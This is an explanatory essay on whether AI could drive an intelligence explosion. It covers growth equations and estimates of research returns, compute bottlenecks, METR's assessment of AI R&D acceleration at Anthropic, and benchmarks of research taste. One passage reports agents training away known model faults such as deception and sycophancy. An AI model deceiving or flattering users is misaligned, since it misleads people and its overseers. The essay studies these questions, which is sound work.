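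His main counterexample to Chollet's argument about civilization is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go from scratch. After playing against itself for three days, it surpassed what people had learned about the game over many generations. This refutes any general rule that a single system can't outdo what a civilization has learned. But a Go program is given the exact rules and gets the result as soon as each game ends. AI researchers have to run costly experiments and argue about what the results mean, so success at Go is weak evidence that a system could do the same in designing AI.

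Chollet also denied that human brains had ever been a significant bottleneck in AI research. Yudkowsky asks what would happen if researchers thought 1,000 times faster but had only ordinary computers, and guesses that progress might be 50 times faster. That guess is optimistic about bottlenecks, because it implies that only about 2% of research time goes on work that faster thinking can't shorten, such as waiting for experiments. If the share were 10%, as in Thorstad's example about speeding up algorithms, progress could never be more than ten times as fast.

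Language models are some evidence for both men's views. They learned from text that people wrote over centuries, so they depend on civilization as Chollet describes. But GPT-6.2 Astra still produced the main ideas for the new minimum spanning tree algorithm, which specialists with access to the same books had failed to find for decades. Chollet's argument is therefore a better reason to expect delays than to rule out an explosion.

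### What changes when the loop runs through people

Good thought that until the ultraintelligent machine arrived, close partnerships between people and machines would probably produce the best intellectual work, with the machine calculating quickly and the person supplying imagination. He expected the partnerships' achievements by about 1980 to encourage large grants for further development. In his account, partnerships contribute to the explosion only by helping to fund the machine that causes it.

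For people with language models to start an explosion themselves, a different set of premises has to be true:

1. People with a model are better at designing models than people without one.
2. They use that advantage to build a better model than they otherwise could.
3. The better model raises what they can do together by at least as large a proportion.
4. Each round comes soon after the last.
5. People keep contributing something that the model can't do by itself.

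The first of these is much easier to meet than Good's definition, because the model only has to help people, not surpass them. Nobody's retained ability has to rise either. A researcher could end up no more intelligent than before, as long as each new model made the research go better.

The third condition is harder to meet than the proportionality thesis was for machines, because only the model improves. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, of which the model can do 80 and a person has to do 20. A model that works twice as fast cuts the total to 60 hours, and one that works ten times as fast cuts it to 28. However fast the model gets, the person still needs 20 hours, so the project can never go more than five times as fast. This calculation leaves out the possibility that better models might also think of better projects, but people would still need time to understand and approve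 them.

Developers could raise the limit by reducing the human share. If the person has to spend only 5 hours, the project can go up to 20 times as fast, and removing the human share entirely removes this limit. But then the fifth premise is false, because people are no longer part of the loop. As the process becomes more explosive, it resembles Good's machine more closely and has less to do with human intelligence. Chalmers reaches a similar view by a different argument. He counts people with brain implants or powerful enough external tools as a possible form of AI+, but he suspects that any enhancement that keeps a biological brain at its centre will be at best the first stage of an explosion.

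Language models already meet some of the premises of both arguments.

| Premise | Language models in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Surpass every person at every intellectual activity | No. The best models still fail at ordinary office work |
| Come from a method that developers can extend | Yes, so far. More compute, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning have all raised scores |
| Can do part of the work of designing AI | Yes. AlphaEvolve, for example, revises and tests programs |
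| Can design a better successor without people | Not shown |
| Bring at least proportionate gains in design ability | Unknown |
| Allow each round to follow quickly | In part. New models arrive within months, but chips and data centres take longer |

The "no" in the first row is less decisive than it looks. Chalmers points out that the process could in principle begin with a system well below the human level in overall intelligence, if it is good enough at improving itself. A model that designs cluttered charts might still be excellent at finding faster ways to train models. Likewise, a model's record score on a mathematics benchmark doesn't show that it can design a better model, which is the only ability that would meet Good's unstated premises.

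## Calculating when a feedback loop speeds up or dies out

Good assumed that each machine would improve on the last by enough, and soon enough, to cause an explosion. In 1995, the economist Charles Jones published an equation to explain how research drives economic growth. It also shows how much improvement an explosion requires, and most recent work on intelligence explosions starts from it.

### The growth equation

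Let A be software efficiency, the amount of useful AI work that developers get from a given stock of chips. If A doubles, the same chips do twice as much. Let E be research effort, for example the number of researchers. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives the equation in this form:

growth rate of A = θ × E^λ × A^(−β)

The growth rate is the percentage by which A rises in a month or a year, and θ (theta) is a constant that sets the overall pace. λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number raises the growth rate by only 41%, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. β measures how fast ideas get harder to find, and is unrelated to the β in the scaling law. If β is 1, the growth rate from the same number of researchers halves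 each time A doubles.

With a fixed team and a β of 1, if the first doubling takes six months, the second takes a year and the third takes two years. AI companies have avoided this slowdown partly by hiring many more people.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so effort rises in step with efficiency. Replacing E with cA, where c is the stock of compute, gives

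growth rate of A = θ × c^λ × A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises. If they are equal, the growth rate stays the same and growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. Researchers usually express this as the ratio r = λ / β, called the returns to research. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and the growth rate rises only if r is above 1.

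Each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling takes six months. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last, so successive doublings take 6, 5.2 and 4.5 months, and so on. At r = 0.8, each takes 1.15 times as long, which gives 6, 6.9 and 7.9 months.

| Total rise in efficiency | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
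| 32-fold (5 doublings) | 23 months | 30 months | 40 months |
| 1,000-fold (10 doublings) | 35 months | 5 years | 10 years |
| 1,000,000-fold (20 doublings) | 43 months | 10 years | 50 years |

At r = 1.2, an endless series of doublings takes only 6 / (1 − 0.87) ≈ 46 months, after which the equation gives an infinite A. At r = 0.8, the loop dies out, but software still becomes a thousand times more efficient in ten years.

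r decides whether growth accelerates, but the difference between λ and β decides how quickly. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is still 1.2, but the endless series takes 90 months instead of 46. The slower version may be more realistic. With a β of 1, an r of 1.2 requires a λ of 1.2, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the growth rate. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because people who work on the same problems get in each other's way.

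### Why the curve never reaches infinity

In the equation, every small gain immediately helps produce the next one, but in practice developers have to finish a round of improvement before they can use the result. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the length of a round the generation time. He compares the process to a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker. The sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back, so the volume rises in steps rather than smoothly.

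If no round can take less than a month, there are at most 46 rounds in 46 months. Each adds a finite amount, so the total gain is finite. Growth can still be faster than exponential. Suppose A starts at 1 and each round adds the square of its current value. A goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five rounds, more than 3 million. But A can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the rounds shorten fast enough for infinitely many to fit before that date, as in Chalmers's example of machines that each run twice as fast as the last. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that developers could shorten the rounds indefinitely.

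Training time would probably be the first thing to slow progress below the rate the equation predicts. According to *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), leading developers take about three months to train a new model. In the example with r = 1.2, the doubling time falls to three months after five doublings. From then on, each new training run has to more than double efficiency to keep up with the equation. Developers can make some improvements without training a model from scratch, and they may also find ways to train faster, so training time would delay progress but not cap it.

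Physics limits these improvements, though nobody knows exactly where the limit is. Davidson and colleagues estimate that software could become about a trillion times more efficient (12 factors of ten). They assume that the first AI to match top human experts would need about 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a person does. Matching human learning efficiency would therefore account for five of the twelve factors, and they guess that another seven might be possible. Chips could improve about a millionfold before they approach Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information.

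They also suggest that progress could become at most about 100 times faster than in recent years, with effective compute (the amount of hardware combined with the efficiency of software) doubling roughly every day. One of their reasons is that fruit flies, each with a working brain, can double their numbers in days. This is weak evidence that factories could make computer chips at that rate.

### What r is likely to be

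If efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily, r is the number of times efficiency doubled in a year divided by the number of times effort doubled. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that the efficiency of AI at a fixed level of performance has risen 2.5-fold a year, which is 1.33 doublings. The staff of leading AI companies has grown nearly 2.4-fold a year, or 1.24 doublings. Therefore

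r = 1.33 / 1.24 = 1.07

The best data come from chess. Developers of the open-source program Stockfish test every proposed change, so Epoch AI could compare the number of tests with the program's gain in strength. It expressed that gain as the extra computing time needed to achieve the same improvement, and found an r of 0.83. In four other areas, including computer vision, its middle estimates were above 1, but each relied on a single figure for average progress and a count of published researchers.

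Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson were more optimistic about acceleration in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), arguing that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) also puts much of the probability above 1, but warns that the data are weak and the equation may be wrong. The table draws on a comparison by Tadepalli.

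| Source | Area | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Forethought | Several areas of software | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central estimates of r are above 1, but most of the ranges include values both above and below 1. Epoch AI estimates that r is about 0.25 for the whole American economy, so software research has been unusually productive.

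The true value could be lower than these figures suggest. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers measured progress while companies were rapidly adding compute. Some of the gains credited to better software may have depended on that compute, and would be smaller on a fixed stock of chips. The true value could also be higher, because most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training, such as better ways of using tools. They also treat a more capable AI researcher as equivalent to a larger number of weaker ones, although it may be that no number of mediocre researchers can replace an excellent one.

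Small differences in r lead to very different forecasts. Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, average Ho and Whitfill's results to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. They start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, so progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months. With the same r but a λ of 1, that would take about 23 months.

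With Tadepalli's r of 1.07 and a β of 1, software would have to become about 200 trillion times more efficient before the growth rate rose tenfold. That is more than the trillionfold improvement that Davidson and colleagues think possible, so progress would never become ten times as fast by this route. Both values of r are well within the published uncertainty, so nobody can yet tell from them whether to expect an explosion.

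### Software, chips and factories

The calculation so far keeps the number and quality of chips fixed. Davidson and colleagues add two feedback loops, one in which AI designs better chips and one in which AI and robots build more of them. The loops combine into three types of explosion. A software explosion needs only better programs, an AI-technology explosion also needs better chips, and a full-stack explosion needs the whole industrial base, including mines, chip factories and power supplies.

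| Type | Longest delay in the loop | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for effective compute to grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training new models (about three months) | 50% | 10^12-fold |
| AI-technology | Making enough new chips (many months) | 75% | 10^18-fold |
| Full-stack | Building chip factories (years) | 90% | 10^23-fold |

The percentages are rough judgements. They assume that AI has already automated the work in question and that neither regulation nor conflict interferes, so they are not forecasts.

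Hardware research has much higher returns than software research. The 18-fold rise in chip research that Thorstad cites is about 4.2 doublings, while Moore's law gives about 21 doublings of transistors over the same 43 years. So r was about 5, which matches Davidson and colleagues' estimate for computing power per dollar. Thorstad is right that chip improvements became harder to find, but r already includes that effect and is still far above the threshold of 1. The comparable figure for an AI loop would be lower, because chip companies also spent more on laboratories and equipment, which AI researchers could not replace by thinking.

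The full-stack loop is the simplest to calculate. If robots can build everything needed to make more robots, twice as many robots can build twice as much, and any improvement in their design pushes the return above 1. Shortages of raw materials would lower the return. The loop would also be slow at first, because new factories would take years to build.

Davidson and colleagues therefore consider several sequences plausible. Software might quickly become about a thousand times more efficient, then stall until industry catches up. The software loop might instead be too weak to accelerate, and a full-stack explosion could build up gradually. Or software might improve at least a millionfold within months and then shorten the delays in making chips. Showing that software alone can't cause an explosion would thus rule out only the fastest route.

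### Would a fixed stock of chips be enough?

AI systems doing research would need chips both to run themselves and to run experiments. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. If an AI system needs about 500,000 tokens to do what a person does in a working day, OpenAI could run 20 million AI researchers. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and it assumes that AI systems as good as human experts would need no more computing power to run than today's systems.

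Those 20 million researchers would have to share the remaining chips for their experiments. Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers and enough compute for 100 experiments a week. Hiring 900 more researchers could speed up progress a great deal if careful thought can replace experiments, but would add almost nothing if every new idea needs its own experiment.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how easily one input can replace another. When σ is 0, neither input can replace the other, as with bicycle frames and wheels. When σ is above 1, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other.

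In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from the staff and compute of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In their basic version, compute and researchers were good substitutes, which would allow a software explosion. In a second version, they used the same data but assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. σ then came out near zero, which would prevent a software explosion.

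Better software would not remove the second kind of bottleneck. If efficiency doubles, an experiment of a given size needs half as much compute. But developers can then also train a model that is effectively twice as large, and if experiments have to grow in proportion to the model, developers can't run any more of them than before.

Several findings suggest that compute matters a great deal. OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and other work outside its final training runs, according to an estimate cited in Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They also cite evidence that training efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. To show why this matters, Cunningham and colleagues imagine an extreme case in which

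capability = T × (A or T, whichever is smaller)

T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A above 100 has no effect until someone adds more chips.

Another proposed explanation for the difference between large and small models is that companies expected to have more compute every year, so they may have looked mainly for methods that work well at large scale. If their stock of chips were fixed, they would have more reason to look for methods that don't need large scale.

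Scaling laws are good evidence for the more optimistic side, because developers can use results from small models to plan much larger ones. Some experiments can therefore be smaller than the system they are meant to improve. AI researchers might also learn more from each experiment or stop failing ones early. Nobody has yet shown that these methods work for most of the discoveries that developers need.

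Limited compute could also slow progress without stopping it. The equation for general technological progress in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a weight of 0.7 to thinking and 0.3 to physical work and equipment, based on labour's share of research spending. If the same weights applied to AI research and the equipment stayed fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers would raise research effort by only about 62%. Growth would then accelerate only if r exceeded 1 / 0.7, or about 1.43. Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models is above that threshold, while Tadepalli's is below it.

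Companies could settle much of this dispute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly giving research teams different amounts of labour and compute, perhaps with AI systems supplying the labour to keep the cost down. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

### When people stay in the loop

The same equation can describe people who use AI models to build better ones. Suppose the number of researchers is fixed and each one's output is proportional to A^γ, where γ (gamma) measures how strongly better software raises that output. Using illustrative values, doubling A doubles a researcher's output if γ is 1 and raises it by 41% if γ is 0.5.

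Effort now rises as A^γ instead of A, so the growth rate of A depends on A^(λγ − β). The loop accelerates only if

r × γ > 1

With an r of 1.2 and a γ of 0.5, the product is 0.6 and the loop dies out. If β is 1, each doubling takes 1.32 times as long as the last. A thousandfold improvement then takes more than 23 years, compared with 35 months when AI does all the research. People would sustain an explosion at this r only if γ were above 0.83, meaning each doubling of efficiency raised their output by at least 78%.

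Cunningham and colleagues also multiply the links in the loop. Taking r to be about 1, they estimate that the loop can sustain itself only if a model raises research productivity by 15% for each extra point on the Epoch index. Even a generous reading of what Anthropic's staff report about their own work gives only about 9% a point, equivalent to a γ of about 0.56. On these numbers the loop can't yet sustain itself, although Cunningham and colleagues think it is getting stronger. If r were 1.89 instead of 1, the same γ would be just enough.

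γ would also fall over time if people had to keep doing part of the work. In the earlier example of the 100-hour project, 20 hours stay at human pace, so output can never rise more than fivefold. If the other 80 hours of work speed up in proportion to A, γ is 0.8 at the start, but it drops to 0.5 once A has quadrupled and to 0.2 once A has risen 16-fold. With an r of 1.2, this loop never accelerates. With an r of 1.9, it accelerates until A is about 3.6 times its starting value and then slows down.

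The fivefold limit assumes that researchers need every task in a fixed proportion. If they can partly make up for slow human work by doing more of what AI does well, the limit is higher. Tadepalli's formula for it is

limit = (1 / human share)^(1 / (1 − σ))

Here σ measures how easily one research task can replace another. When the human share is a fifth, the limit is 5 if σ is 0, but about 62 if σ is 0.61, the value Tadepalli considers most plausible.

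The human share can shrink too. Tadepalli estimates from the lengths of tasks in METR's tests that each time models double the length of task they can do, they take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. A human share of 20% would fall to 8% after one doubling and to 3.2% after two. This assumes that METR's 96 tasks are a fair sample of AI research, and that a task's length determines how hard it is for AI. People might keep doing work that depends on judgement for much longer.

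An explosion requires the human share to shrink fast enough and software efficiency to rise fast enough. If only the first happens, the same chips keep having to do more kinds of work, and there are never enough AI researchers. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges, and both conditions held in 49% of them. In another 37%, only the efficiency condition failed. The 49% depends on which ranges he chose, and his calculation leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so it is not the probability of an explosion.

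In the popular claim, human ability jumps once, to an IQ of 200 or 300. Suppose a new model makes every AI researcher ten times as productive and has no further effect on them. With a λ of 1.2, the growth rate of A immediately rises about 16-fold, and a doubling that would have taken six months takes less than two weeks. But with a β of 1, each later doubling takes twice as long as the one before. The first four take just under six months in total, and the fifth alone takes six months. After four doublings, software is 16 times as efficient, but progress is back to its old pace and still slowing. To keep it accelerating, each new model would have to make the researchers more productive again.

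## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

To find out whether new models are making AI research faster, someone has to estimate a ratio:

speed-up = pace of AI progress with AI's help / pace without it

To measure how much AI speeds up research, evaluators would need to compare a company's pace with AI to the pace it would have without AI at the same time, with the same staff and chips. Nobody can observe the pace without AI, because no leading laboratory has stopped using it. Evaluators therefore compare today's pace with an earlier one and judge how much of the difference AI caused.

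If a company's rate of progress doubles, AI has doubled it only if AI caused the whole increase. Suppose the company's models used to gain 10 points a year on some index and now gain 20. If AI caused 80% of the increase, the models would gain 12 points a year without it, so AI makes progress 20 / 12 = 1.67 times as fast. If AI caused half of the increase, the speed-up is only 20 / 15 = 1.33.

### Why the easiest numbers mislead

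Companies can easily count code, but the count can overstate how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025. People write more code when it takes little effort, and some of the extra code may be for tools that nobody would have bothered to build before. Writing code is also only part of research. If it takes 30% of a project and AI makes that part eight times as fast, the whole project is only 1.36 times as fast.

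The share of work that AI does has a similar weakness. Claude has led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development since August and takes some part in more than 90% of it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). If the 26% took no time and nothing else changed, research would go 1.35 times as fast. If Claude instead made 90% of the work twice as fast, research would go 1.8 times as fast. An outsider can't tell from the published shares which of these is closer to the truth.

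Staff surveys give the highest figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that in informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considers the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. METR had criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May for its sample size and the framing of its questions.

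People can also work much faster without producing much more of value. In another METR survey from May 2026, people reported a median threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work. Someone who makes six charts in the time that two used to take has tripled their speed, but the extra four may be worth little. Even the reported gain in value may be too high, since the programmers in METR's first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

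Timing people has also become harder because, as METR noted in February, many developers now run several AI agents at once. If a programmer starts three agents at nine and all of them finish at noon, each task took three hours, but the programmer averaged one task an hour.

Benchmark scores measure progress more directly, but they don't show what caused it. The faster trend that came with reasoning models began as companies were expanding reinforcement learning and letting models work longer on each question, so it isn't evidence that AI was doing the research. Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of the four capability measures it examined, but not in the one based on a benchmark called WeirdML.

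### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough attempt to estimate the ratio so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time inside the company. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on training, compute, staffing and the scores of unreleased models.

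The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

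METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled, that share implies a speed-up of 1.67 from AI, as in the example above. The speed-up would be 1.2 if the pace were 1.3 times as fast as before, and 2.1 if it were three times as fast.

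| Measure at Anthropic | Increase |
|---|---|
| Staff's own estimates of their productivity | about 12 times |
| Code shipped per engineer | 8 times |
| Pace of progress on Anthropic's index | 1.9 times |
| Part of a doubled pace due to AI, on METR's guess | about 1.7 times |

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other methods of analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 instead of 1.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic understated its earlier scores, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

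The index also covers tasks that are easy to grade. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that progress on messier work may not have accelerated as much. This is a serious possibility because the best models of autumn 2026 still failed Epoch's tests of ordinary office work.

Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a reply that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to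 go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the work.

METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic. One METR team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. The larger problem is that a single organization has measured a single company, mostly with that company's own index.

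Anthropic's own figures are in the same range. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz) cites two of Anthropic's system cards, the safety documents published with new models. The card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave at least 1.5, and the card for Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7. METR's 1.9 is higher than the system card figures because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released.

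### How a doubled pace could require a tenfold researcher

The staff's figure of 12 could be right even though the index's is 1.9. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, argues that if AI has doubled overall progress, researchers must be working far more than twice as fast (Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

Cotra's calculation starts with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. Because the two multiply, their growth rates add. Suppose each normally contributes one unit of growth a year, for a total of two. If the total doubles to four while compute still contributes one, software has to contribute three, which is three times its old rate. If software normally contributes two thirds of the growth, it has to speed up 2.5-fold for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow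 for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.

Researchers also need experiments to improve software. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so progress is proportional to the square root of each. Without extra experiments, the company needs four times as much labour to double progress and nine times as much to triple it. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so sustaining it takes more and more labour. Cotra roughly estimates that sustaining it today would take 10 times as much labour.

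She notes that this is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported. But the agreement is weak confirmation, because the estimate depends heavily on the weight given to labour. If that weight were 0.7 instead of 0.5, the range of 4–9 would fall to 2.7–4.8.

Cotra compares the effect to researchers living through ten days for every day in the outside world. This comparison describes the performance of researchers and Claude together. Nobody has tested whether Anthropic's researchers have become better at research without Claude, so even a correct figure of 10 would not measure their unaided intelligence.

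### Choosing experiments

Faster coding helps less if researchers run the wrong experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI systems choose experiments and learn from the results. Its eight open-ended research tasks include selecting text to train a language model and making a model resist hostile prompts.

The system being tested acts as the Researcher, which describes experiments and interprets their results but isn't allowed to run them. Claude Opus 4.8 always acts as the Coder, which runs the experiments on a single H100, a powerful AI chip. An attempt ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours in total. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, who worked under the same limits with the same Coder. The best expert attempt on each task set the standard.

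The main result is a compute multiplier. If the expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a certain score and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Opus 4.8 had 0.84, and GPT-4, from 2023, had 0.03. The method favors the experts, because it compares the best human attempt with an average of the model's runs. A run by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

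The multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. The quality of their final results has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The two trends can differ because progress on a task usually slows down. In a hypothetical example, an expert scores 90 points after 10 hours and 100 after 40. A model that always scores a ninth higher reaches 100 points after 10 hours, a quarter of the expert's time, so its multiplier is 4. But after 40 hours it has only 111 points. Forecasters who treat the three-month doubling as the growth of research ability in general are therefore using the faster of the two trends.

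Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas by having an AI system classify 540 of the models' official submissions. It found none with a component that was new to the literature, and none among the human experts' submissions either. Most of the experts' work combined known methods, and so did the work of the better models.

The experts did have one clear advantage in telling real improvements from chance. The strongest began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it could more easily mistake luck for progress. GPT-6 Astra had made a comparable error in Epoch's test when it treated missing answers as a finding.

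Models also depend on having a clear score to improve. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts did not attempt the version with hidden scoring. But researchers at AI companies often have to invent their own measures of success, so the higher figure probably overstates how well the models would do in that work.

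The results would change forecasts considerably if they carried over to real laboratories. Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate into the AI Futures Model, a simulation of AI progress. The chance that better research judgement alone would keep progress accelerating rose from 51% to 88%. They also applied the rate to Cunningham and colleagues' condition for a self-sustaining loop. The condition held over most of the plausible range, but only in a laboratory where AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. When a third of the spending still went to human researchers, it held over a much smaller range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of the budget. Jaffe and Sherburn call these calculations naive extrapolations, not forecasts.

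### Safety research and the judgement of proposals

AI can also do safety research, which might keep safety from falling behind if capabilities accelerate. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten known faults of language models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents devised training methods and data, then tried to improve several safety scores at once without making the model less capable.

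The agents' best methods substantially reduced all ten faults and outperformed ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The improvements also held on a benchmark the agents had not used and in models up to 4.7 times larger. Starting the agents with human ideas didn't help. This is strong evidence that AI can do useful research when a benchmark already measures the problem. Researchers still have to find the faults that no benchmark measures, and the experiment didn't test whether AI could do this.

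Judging which research is worth doing is harder to automate. For *TASTE* (August 2026), Hasan Baig, Hailey Joren and Joe Benton asked models to choose the better of two proposals for safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all 92 pairs of proposals, and the labels are based on the preferences of experienced researchers. The best model agreed with the labels 60% of the time, and Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with them 77% of the time. In a rerun that Sarah Wang published in November, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

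Random guessing would give 50%, and with 92 pairs the margin of error is about ten percentage points. So even the 60% score is barely distinguishable from guessing, and a score slightly below half doesn't mean that a model prefers bad proposals. The researchers who supplied the labels could also discuss and revise their judgements, but the models could not. Agreeing with experts is a weaker standard than predicting which proposals would work, because the experts might be wrong.

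*TASTE* and TasteVal don't contradict each other, because a model can be excellent at choosing the next experiment when it has a score to raise but poor at choosing a research question when it doesn't. If models improve slowly at choosing research questions, people will stay involved in AI research for longer and limit how fast it can go.

### Is an explosion under way?

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) that the feedback loop in which AI helps to improve itself is too weak to be self-sustaining. He estimates that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger, though he still expects extraordinarily rapid progress. The blogger Noah Smith summarizes Naam's reasons in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Noahpinion, November 2026): OpenAI's data showed AI automating only short pieces of research, each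 gain in capability should produce a smaller speed-up than the last, further progress needs exponentially more compute and money, and AI progress had shown no sign of accelerating.

METR's assessment, which appeared two months after Naam wrote, is the best answer to the last point. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models can still argue that the pace has hardly changed. The acceleration becomes clear when METR adds unreleased models. The assessment covers only one company, but it shows that the public record can lag behind what is happening inside a laboratory.

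Naam's point about diminishing returns has more support. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas agree that progress has accelerated, but find that each further unit of progress has taken more resources, and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out, because r can be above 1 even when ideas get harder to find. Estimates of the shortfall also differ. Naam says the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, while the figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply only about 1.7 times.

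The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably to solving one of the field's most famous problems in a few years. He argues that in both fields a persistent system can find many things that people have overlooked. The comparison works well for tasks like those in TasteVal but less well for deciding what to study, because AI researchers often start without the kind of precise statement that mathematicians try to prove.

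An intelligence explosion would require the pace of research to keep rising, not just double once. If the pace stays at twice the old rate for three years, a company makes six years of progress at the old rate. If it doubles again each year, the company makes 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 years of progress in the same time. METR has measured a single change of pace, which is consistent with both cases. It saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it is not confident in that conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work.

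Still, a doubling by 2026 is more than most forecasters expected. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports the chance that growth in effective compute would accelerate threefold by 2029, with a median forecast of 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. The doubling of Anthropic's pace is a different measure and less than threefold, but it came more than two years before the forecast's deadline. It fits Benjamin Todd's finding that forecasters have usually been too cautious about AI.

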